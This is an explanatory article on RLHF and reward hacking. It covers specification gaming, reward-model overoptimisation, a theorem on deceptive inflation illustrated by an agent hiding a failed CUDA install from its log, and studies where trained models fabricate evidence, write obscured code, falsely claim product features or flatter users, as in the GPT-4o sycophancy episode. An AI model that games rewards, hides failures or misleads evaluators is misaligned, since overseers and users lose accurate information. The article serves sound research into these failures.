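# RLHF and reward hacking: how learning from human judgement replaces faulty rewards and can reward misleading the judge

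## From rewards written by hand to rewards learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of the system's output, a second neural network learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and the system then trains on that network's scores. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind gave the method its modern form in 2017, working with video games and simulated robots. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022. It is now one of several stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

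RLHF grew out of a difficulty with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program follows a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action available in a given situation. Its actions earn a reward, which is a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward. In a video game, the obvious choice is the score.

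OpenAI used the score in this way for CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that researchers trained a policy on the score, assuming that a high score would go with a well-run race. The boat instead circled in an isolated lagoon, timing its turns to knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20% higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

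This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what its designer wanted. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had collected about 60 cases, blame the reward rather than the learning algorithm, which did its job. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A designer can patch that reward by also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. But each patch covers a trick that somebody has already thought of. Better algorithms make the problem worse, because they may find an odd solution that a weaker one would have missed. A small error in the reward can stay harmless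 until the training improves.

Reward hacking is any case in which the training reward rises while performance on the true goal stalls or gets worse, whether a person wrote the reward or a network learned it.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Anyone who watched the boat for a minute would have known that something was wrong, even if they couldn't write a formula for good racing. OpenAI suggested at the time that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. But having people score everything a system did was impractical, because reinforcement learning systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. People couldn't always demonstrate the task instead, since it is hard to show a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body how to move.

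Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to judge a tiny sample of the behaviour and trained a network to judge the rest. The people are the raters. The network is the reward model: it learns to predict which behaviour raters prefer, and its score then serves as the reward. Three processes make up the method:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total score that the reward model gives to its behaviour.
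2. The system takes pairs of clips from that behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a rater, who picks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, so that its scores come to agree with the raters' choices.

All three processes run at the same time. The policy's new behaviour keeps supplying clips for the raters to judge, their answers keep updating the reward model, and the policy trains on the updated scores.

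Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Before rating an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only by events they saw in it. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average. The raters compared clips instead of scoring them because people gave comparisons more consistently than absolute scores.

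A comparison reveals only which of two clips is better, while the training algorithm needs a number for each moment. Christiano and colleagues linked the two with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Let S₁ be the sum of the scores that the reward model gives to the moments in clip 1, and S₂ the same sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is then

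P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Suppose the clips have summed scores of 3 and 1. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, the predicted preference for the first clip is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Scores of 13 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters.

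Raters also make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better. The authors therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. In the example, this lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84. It also caps predictions at 0.95, however far apart the two scores are.

To fit the reward model, the training algorithm minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a set of predicted probabilities fits the answers that came in:

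loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1) ]

The sum covers every pair except those the rater marked "can't tell". If the rater chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0; if the rater called a tie, both are 0.5. With the prediction of 0.84 for clip 1, choosing clip 1 adds about 0.17 to the loss, and choosing clip 2 adds about 1.8. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total, so an unexpected answer changes the scores much more than an expected one. The fitted model can then score everything the policy does, including the more than 99% that no rater looks at.

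### What a few hundred comparisons could teach

Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the policy and used to measure success. In eight simulated robotics tasks, training on about 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the real reward. The results with human raters come from a single run per task, and an author did the rating on two of the tasks, so small differences mean little. The researchers also replaced the human rater with a program that always picks the clip with more of the real reward. With 1,400 of these simulated comparisons, training on the learned reward worked slightly better than training on the real one. They tentatively suggest that this is because the learned reward gives credit earlier, to behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

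Training on 5,500 human comparisons per game gave mixed results across seven Atari games. The best result was in Enduro, a driving game, where raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car. The policy learned more from their judgements than the same kind of algorithm learned from the game's own score. In most of the other games, human answers worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Simulated answers equalled or came close to training on the real score in BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up with it in Breakout or Space Invaders. On Qbert, where a character hops across blocks to change their colour, the policy trained on human comparisons never beat the first level. The authors suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, also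 counts Breakout as a failure.

The method is meant to teach behaviour for which no reward exists. In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned from about 900 comparisons to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the move. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a rater's time, while the policy built up about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick by hand. Their formula rewarded the speed of backward rotation, scaled up with small weights on height, joint activity and backward movement. It produced a flip, but by their own account a much less elegant one.

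One task and one hand-written attempt are weak evidence about speed, and the feedback for the backflip came from the authors, who knew the system well. The two methods differ more clearly in the kind of work they require. Whoever wrote the reward by hand had to choose 0.3 as the weight for height, whereas the rater only had to see which backflip was better.

### Why the comparisons have to keep coming

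In one variant of the experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A simulated rater made the comparisons, so no comparison was wrong about the score.

The problem arose because early clips show a beginner's play. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that no clip contained, where the reward model's score is a guess. Some of these scores are too high, and training pushes the policy towards the situations that receive them. Leike and colleagues explain the Pong rallies this way and call them reward hacking, although the reward was learned rather than written by hand.

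Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, isolated the effect in a follow-up on nine games. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies on them from scratch. Starting with a finished reward model did not significantly help in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the results were much worse, and the reward model's score rose while the game's own score fell sharply. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. When comparisons continued during training, a policy that exploited a loophole often enough did so in the clips shown to the rater, who marked the behaviour down, and the reward model changed. Most of their experiments used a simulated rater, though, which read the game's real score and so could not be misled by how the behaviour looked.

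RLHF does fix one problem with the reward in CoastRunners. A programmer has to anticipate the circling in the lagoon to write a reward that rules it out, but a rater only has to see it. Shown one clip of the boat circling and another of it racing, the rater can choose the racing, and after enough such comparisons circling no longer gets a high reward. This works only if the loophole is visible. A clip of a second or two may be too short to tell whether a boat is circling or turning a corner, and OpenAI had already seen a robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

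### The version used for language models

Language models use the same scheme, with written answers in place of clips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried it on writing style and summaries, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate, and then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. A reward model learned from pairs of ranked answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, and reinforcement learning trained the policy on its score. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The method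 also includes a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which is subtracted from the reward and grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy receives R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)), where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty lowers its reward by 2.3β. Ziegler and colleagues say one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the method from a statistical angle, says it also steadies training when the reward model is noisy or wrong. The penalty thus partly replaces the fresh comparisons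 used in the Atari games. Fresh comparisons still help: in one summarising task, Ziegler and colleagues' raters preferred the policy trained with them 71% of the time over one whose comparisons all came from the starting model. Yet most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues used came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems in 2026 still use the penalty, and that a newer stage of training, with automatic checks as the reward, now often accompanies RLHF.

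## Why an accurate model of human approval can still reward what only looks good

Fresh comparisons and the KL penalty address the risk that a reward model's scores diverge from raters' judgments. But raters make mistakes, and a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce those mistakes.

Three rewards need separate names here. The true reward (R*) measures what people actually want from the system. The rater reward (R_human) measures how much raters approve of its output. The training reward (R_train) is the automatic score that training tries to raise, which in RLHF comes from the reward model. The gap between the score and what people want then has two parts:

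R_train − R* = (R_train − R_human) + (R_human − R*)

The first bracket is reward-model error and the second is rater error. The endless Pong rallies came from reward-model error alone. If raters prefer a false answer to a true one and the reward model predicts that preference, the only error is rater error.

### Reward-model error grows with optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training strongly optimises for an imperfect reward model's score. Human comparisons would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and treated its score as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against the small models while tracking the large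 one's score.

They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score. Under both methods the small model's score went on rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell. This is overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how far the outputs have moved. The large model's score R, set to 0 at the start, followed these curves:

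best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a represents the early gain and b the later loss. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mostly to answers unlike any in the comparisons used to train the reward model. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and it will still do so when answers have become far too long. Random noise in the reward model would not normally explain the fall, because under simple assumptions it makes quality rise more slowly than the score but never drop.

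Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The KL penalty acted only like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the large model's score was the same with or without it, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is still useful if it keeps the policy from going past the peak.

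Collecting fresh comparisons helps more. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and a and b stay the same. The total is then the earlier formula plus b·d·log k. Each doubling of k therefore adds the same amount, so each extra stage adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less with each round.

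How far training can safely go also depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that with M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K). They treat training as picking from a set of answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of N such answers beats the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations, so each further gain requires a much larger set. The number of comparisons limits how many answers training can distinguish, and K limits how selective the policy can be. K should therefore grow in step with log M, because a lower limit leaves information from the comparisons unused and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

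Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the rater and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, although for the smallest reward models log M fitted about as well as √log M. Across this range, a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. In some runs, the researchers also added random errors that changed 33.6% of the labels. The same pattern appeared, though the formula fitted slightly less closely. Such errors largely cancel out because the better answer in each pair was still more likely to win.

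### Rater error does not average out

Labelling errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out. Gao and colleagues identify the mismatch between labels and what people really want as a separate source of overoptimisation, which they leave out of their experiment.

Suppose a policy can answer a question with either a plain correct answer or a fluent wrong one, and raters prefer the wrong one in 70% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that predicts these preferences perfectly must score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate more precise. A sample of 100 will typically put the raters' preference within 5 percentage points of 70%, and a sample of 10,000 within half a point. The correct answer would score higher only if raters preferred the wrong one in less than 50% of comparisons.

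The effect on the policy depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The new probability of each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of the fluent wrong answer therefore grow by a factor of exp(ln(7/3)/β) = (7/3)^(1/β). If the starting model gives that answer 10% of the time, its odds begin at 1 to 9.

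| β | Factor by which the odds grow | Share of wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5.44 | 38% |
| 0.1 | about 4,780 | 99.8% |

A stronger penalty makes the shift smaller, but no value of β reverses it, because the factor is always above 1. The penalty would limit a shift towards better answers in the same way. At β = 0.1, raters would prefer the trained policy to the starting model about 68% of the time, even though training has cut the share of correct answers from 90% to 0.2%. A test that relied on the same raters would therefore make the training look successful.

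Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the general condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Optimal training under the KL penalty makes the trait more common if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's answers to a prompt that have the trait than among those that lack it. In the example at β = 1, with the correct answer's score set to 0, the average is 7/3 for answers with the trait and 1 for those without it.

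When the penalty is very strong, only the two groups' average scores matter. A trait that raters usually prefer may still not spread. For example, nine in ten corrections of a false belief might lose to an agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, while the tenth wins 99% of the time. Agreement would then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the corrections would have the higher average score, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns a 99% win rate into a very large lead in score.

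Shapira and colleagues also checked how public reward models score such answers. For each question, they added a cue that the user held a wrong view, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so optimisation can make a model more truthful when corrections score higher. The experiment doesn't show whether agreeing answers scored well because raters liked such answers or because the reward model had misjudged what raters liked.

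### What raters cannot see

The robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object is a simple case of rater error. OpenAI reported in 2017 that the robot had moved its hand between the camera and the object, which on screen looked much like grasping it. Raters would have made the same mistake in more comparisons from the same camera. The researchers instead drew thick white lines into the scene to help raters judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

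Christiano and colleagues ran into a similar limit in their simulated robotics tasks. The original rewards included a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. A video clip doesn't show torque directly, so the researchers removed the penalty from the rewards they used to measure success. That made the test fairer, but raters who wanted a robot to use less force would still have had little evidence to judge by.

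In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort such cases, along with other problems of RLHF, mainly by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They also call each problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could deal with it, or fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF.

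Partial observation, where raters see only some of what matters, counts as a tractable problem because developers can add a second camera, a depth cue or a fuller log. Misleading raters to win their approval counts as a fundamental problem because the reward model learns what people approve of rather than what is true. An answer that wins approval by misleading people will earn a high reward even if every part of the system works as designed.

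The robot hand fits both descriptions, since the raters had a partial view and it misled them. Showing people everything does not always help, either. Casper and colleagues note that a shortage of time or attention can have the same effect as missing information. A rater with five minutes to check a thousand-line program effectively has a partial view of it. More time would help in some of these cases but not all. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which raters with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

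The researchers who drew this distinction call it soft, and it works better for incentives than for individual cases. Many blind spots can be fixed if somebody notices them and has the resources to fix them. But RLHF still rewards approval, so it keeps rewarding the use of any blind spot that remains.

### A theorem about partial views

Evaluator deception is behaviour that earns reward by giving raters a false belief about its quality. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove when RLHF must lead to something of this kind. Their rater wants the right things but sees only part of what happens. The model works as follows:

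1. The policy produces a sequence of events, and the rater sees an observation of it, such as a log. The same events always produce the same observation.
2. From the observation, the rater forms a belief about what happened, in the form of a probability for each possible sequence of events.
3. The rater works out the average true reward under that belief, and compares observations by these averages, following the Bradley–Terry formula.
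4. The reward model learns from unlimited comparisons, and training finds a policy that maximises its score.

Reward-model error is zero in this model, so only rater error remains. For a policy π, let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the rater overestimates its reward, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

R_human(π) = R*(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a policy that is best by true reward, it has a higher rater reward and the rater overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if, in the same comparison, the rater underestimates it less but its true reward is lower, so that it improves the rater's opinion at the expense of the task. The theorem is that a policy that is best by rater reward but not by true reward must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with any policy that is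 best by true reward but not by rater reward.

The approval-seeking policy has a higher R_human and a lower R* than the truly best policy, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification.

In the podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the theorem, illustrates the two failures with a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Deceptive inflation is sweeping dirt under the couch. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, see the work being done. Emmons adds that the definition of deceptive inflation assumes nothing about what goes on inside the policy. A policy can learn it by trial and error if behaviour that creates a false belief happens to earn more reward.

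### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with a software agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The rater sees only the log. The agent gains 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 if the CUDA installation succeeds, but loses 5 if it fails. The agent can run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off, so that a failure does not appear in the log. It then loses a further r points if the installation fails, because the rater dislikes hidden failures.

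If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. If the rater assigns probability h to a hidden failure, the rater values this log at 1 − h(5 + r), whereas a visible failure leaves a total of −4. Hiding the error therefore looks better whenever h < 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the agent gains by hiding errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that such a log hides a failure.

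The table gives the average reward for two settings, both with r = 1. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 50%. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time and h is 90%.

| After installing the drivers | First setting: true reward | First setting: rater reward | Second setting: true reward | Second setting: rater reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
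| Install CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the best choice is to install CUDA with errors shown, but hiding them gets the highest rater reward. The rater overestimates that policy by 1.5 points, an error called deceptive inflation. In the second setting, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping leaves a silent log, which a suspicious rater reads as a hidden failure, so RLHF favours an attempt that will probably fail visibly, a problem called overjustification. Lang and colleagues ran both cases with a simulated rater, and the learned policies made these choices. Making raters more suspicious can therefore stop an agent from hiding errors but still leave it with a bad policy.

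The analysis assumes that raters assign probabilities to every possible course of events and then average over them. Real raters don't do this, so the authors regard the assumption as optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Their theorem doesn't quantify the loss, and it describes fully optimised policies, whereas real training usually stops short of the optimum. They cite experiments on language models, including those of Wen and colleagues, as evidence that the effect occurs in practice.

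The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward model's score and adjusts the policy until it fits the raters' choices. The policy's probabilities therefore act as an implicit reward, which approximates R_human if raters chose from a partial view. In the 70% example, a perfect fit again multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by (7/3)^(1/β). DPO can also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to judge quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar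 methods.

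## Do language models learn to mislead raters? The evidence and the dispute

The theorem about partial views proves that RLHF can favour misleading output, but doesn't show how often real training produces it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the best-known test with human raters. Wen and colleagues looked for "unintended sophistry" ("U-Sophistry"), in which a model gets better at convincing people that it is right without being right more often, although nobody meant to train it to mislead. Most earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive people.

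### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks whose true reward they could check automatically. The first used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

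The researchers started from two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, and first trained them to imitate good examples. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three training rewards:

- **Task-specific reward model (reading).** It learned from people who had judged answers and arguments to QuALITY questions without a time limit.
- **General reward model (reading).** It learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one.
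- **Two simple tests (programming).** A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they designed a reward that imitates how raters test programs. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. The full set of tests had a lower correlation with the raters' verdicts, at 0.49.

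For the reading task, 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which would take about fifteen minutes to read in full. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and no rater judged the same question twice. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and counted a verdict as approval if the rater was more than 50% confident that the output was correct.

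| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model (reading) | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model (reading) | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two simple tests (programming) | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setting. A change in which questions the model got wrong therefore cannot explain the rise in this rate. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

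The error rate rose for most raters, so a few gullible ones don't account for the result. It went up for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, though the programming result comes from only ten raters and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Raters also put in at least as much effort when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

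As a control, the researchers trained models on the true reward and had raters judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose far less than under the other rewards. So the reward affects how convincing reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs. In the reading task, the true reward gave no credit for a good argument, and raters often found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

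The raters' comments give some idea of how the outputs misled them. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence fitted the answer. When asked about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the statistics persuaded the rater. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters struggled to follow the logic and relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

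### What the reading model could not read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this experiment, which they had set out to build on. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but object that the reading task left the policy almost no honest way to earn its reward.

They found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096. They gave the full and shortened versions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. In 86–88% of cases, the answer was no. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument but none of the story, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text. The human raters in the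 final test did have the story.

Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model and again found that reward rose while accuracy fell. They also found that the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B to 88.5% of questions. A policy that ignores the question will be right about half the time, and the original paper reported accuracy of about 52% before training and 50% after.

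The control complicates this account, because correctness on the reading task did improve when Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could learn at least something about which answers were right, but did not do so when trained on the other rewards.

In their own version, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can handle much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering instead of afterwards. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy ended at 70–72%.

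They give two figures for the starting score, 49% and 36%. The 49% is the right one to compare with the original paper's 52%, since they make that comparison themselves. The 36% comes from the training curve. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the 36% probably counts responses that ended without an answer, which they say was a problem early in training. Measured from 49%, the gain is 23 points instead of 34, which is still large.

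### How far the critique reaches

The critique covers one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the task-specific reading experiment, though its reward model had the same blind spot, and for the programming experiment they only inspected the data. More than a quarter of the answers were still wrong after their training, but they ran no study with human raters, so nobody knows whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

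They also tried to isolate the effect of the missing text by keeping the new model and prompts but shortening the stories again and withholding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the full story accounts for most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the hacking, as they define it, had disappeared even though the stories were cut again. This contradicts their summary, in which they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts may have removed it, but they did not test the two separately.

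Their definition also matters, because they count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. In the usual, wider sense, a run is also reward hacking if the reward climbs while accuracy stays near 50%. That is close to what Wen and colleagues reported, where approval rose with almost no gain in correctness. Only human raters could have shown whether the policy in this last run had become more misleading.

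Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They say they built flaws into the reward models on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision, but never prompted, trained or rewarded a model to deceive people. They say they withheld the story to represent raters who have no time to check a long article. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still depend on them. They defend the word "unintended" but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

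The reply is more persuasive about intention than about realism. A hurried rater can still look up a quotation, and some raters will catch a false one, but a reward model without the story can never check. A policy given only a tenth of the story can do little but present guesses as fact. Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these limits on the models' inputs. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it. A reader could therefore hardly have noticed that the two models' inputs differed.

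The reading-task results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Training against a judge that could not check facts produced arguments that also fooled people who could check them but had little time. The critique does not undermine this finding about human raters, but the finding does not show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect when the policy has the information it needs to answer correctly.

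The programming result holds up better. The experiment cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But most of the descriptions were complete, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. The result is limited as evidence about RLHF because the reward came from two easy tests, not from human judgements.

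*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of the missing story. In its main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants a product with a particular feature. The chatbot always has the full table of features, so it can always answer truthfully, but the shopper never has the table. The shopper's choice is worth −1 if the product lacks the feature, 0 if the shopper buys nothing, and up to 1 if the product is suitable and cheap. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation steadily raised satisfaction, but the value of the choices fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

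*Machine Bullshit* (Liang et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, and on shopping questions the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). However, a language model played the shopper and gave the ratings used for training. The result therefore answers the objection about missing information, but the approval the chatbot learned to win was simulated. The paper also reports an online study in which human participants made better choices and were more satisfied when the chatbot had trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome instead of straight after the conversation.

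### When the users are the raters

Chandna and colleagues do accept that this kind of incentive has affected a commercial product, but the feedback came from users rather than hired raters. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

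OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI had also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

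OpenAI's tests before release did not stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' verdict, a decision it later called wrong. The trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting answers that users liked but that served them badly.

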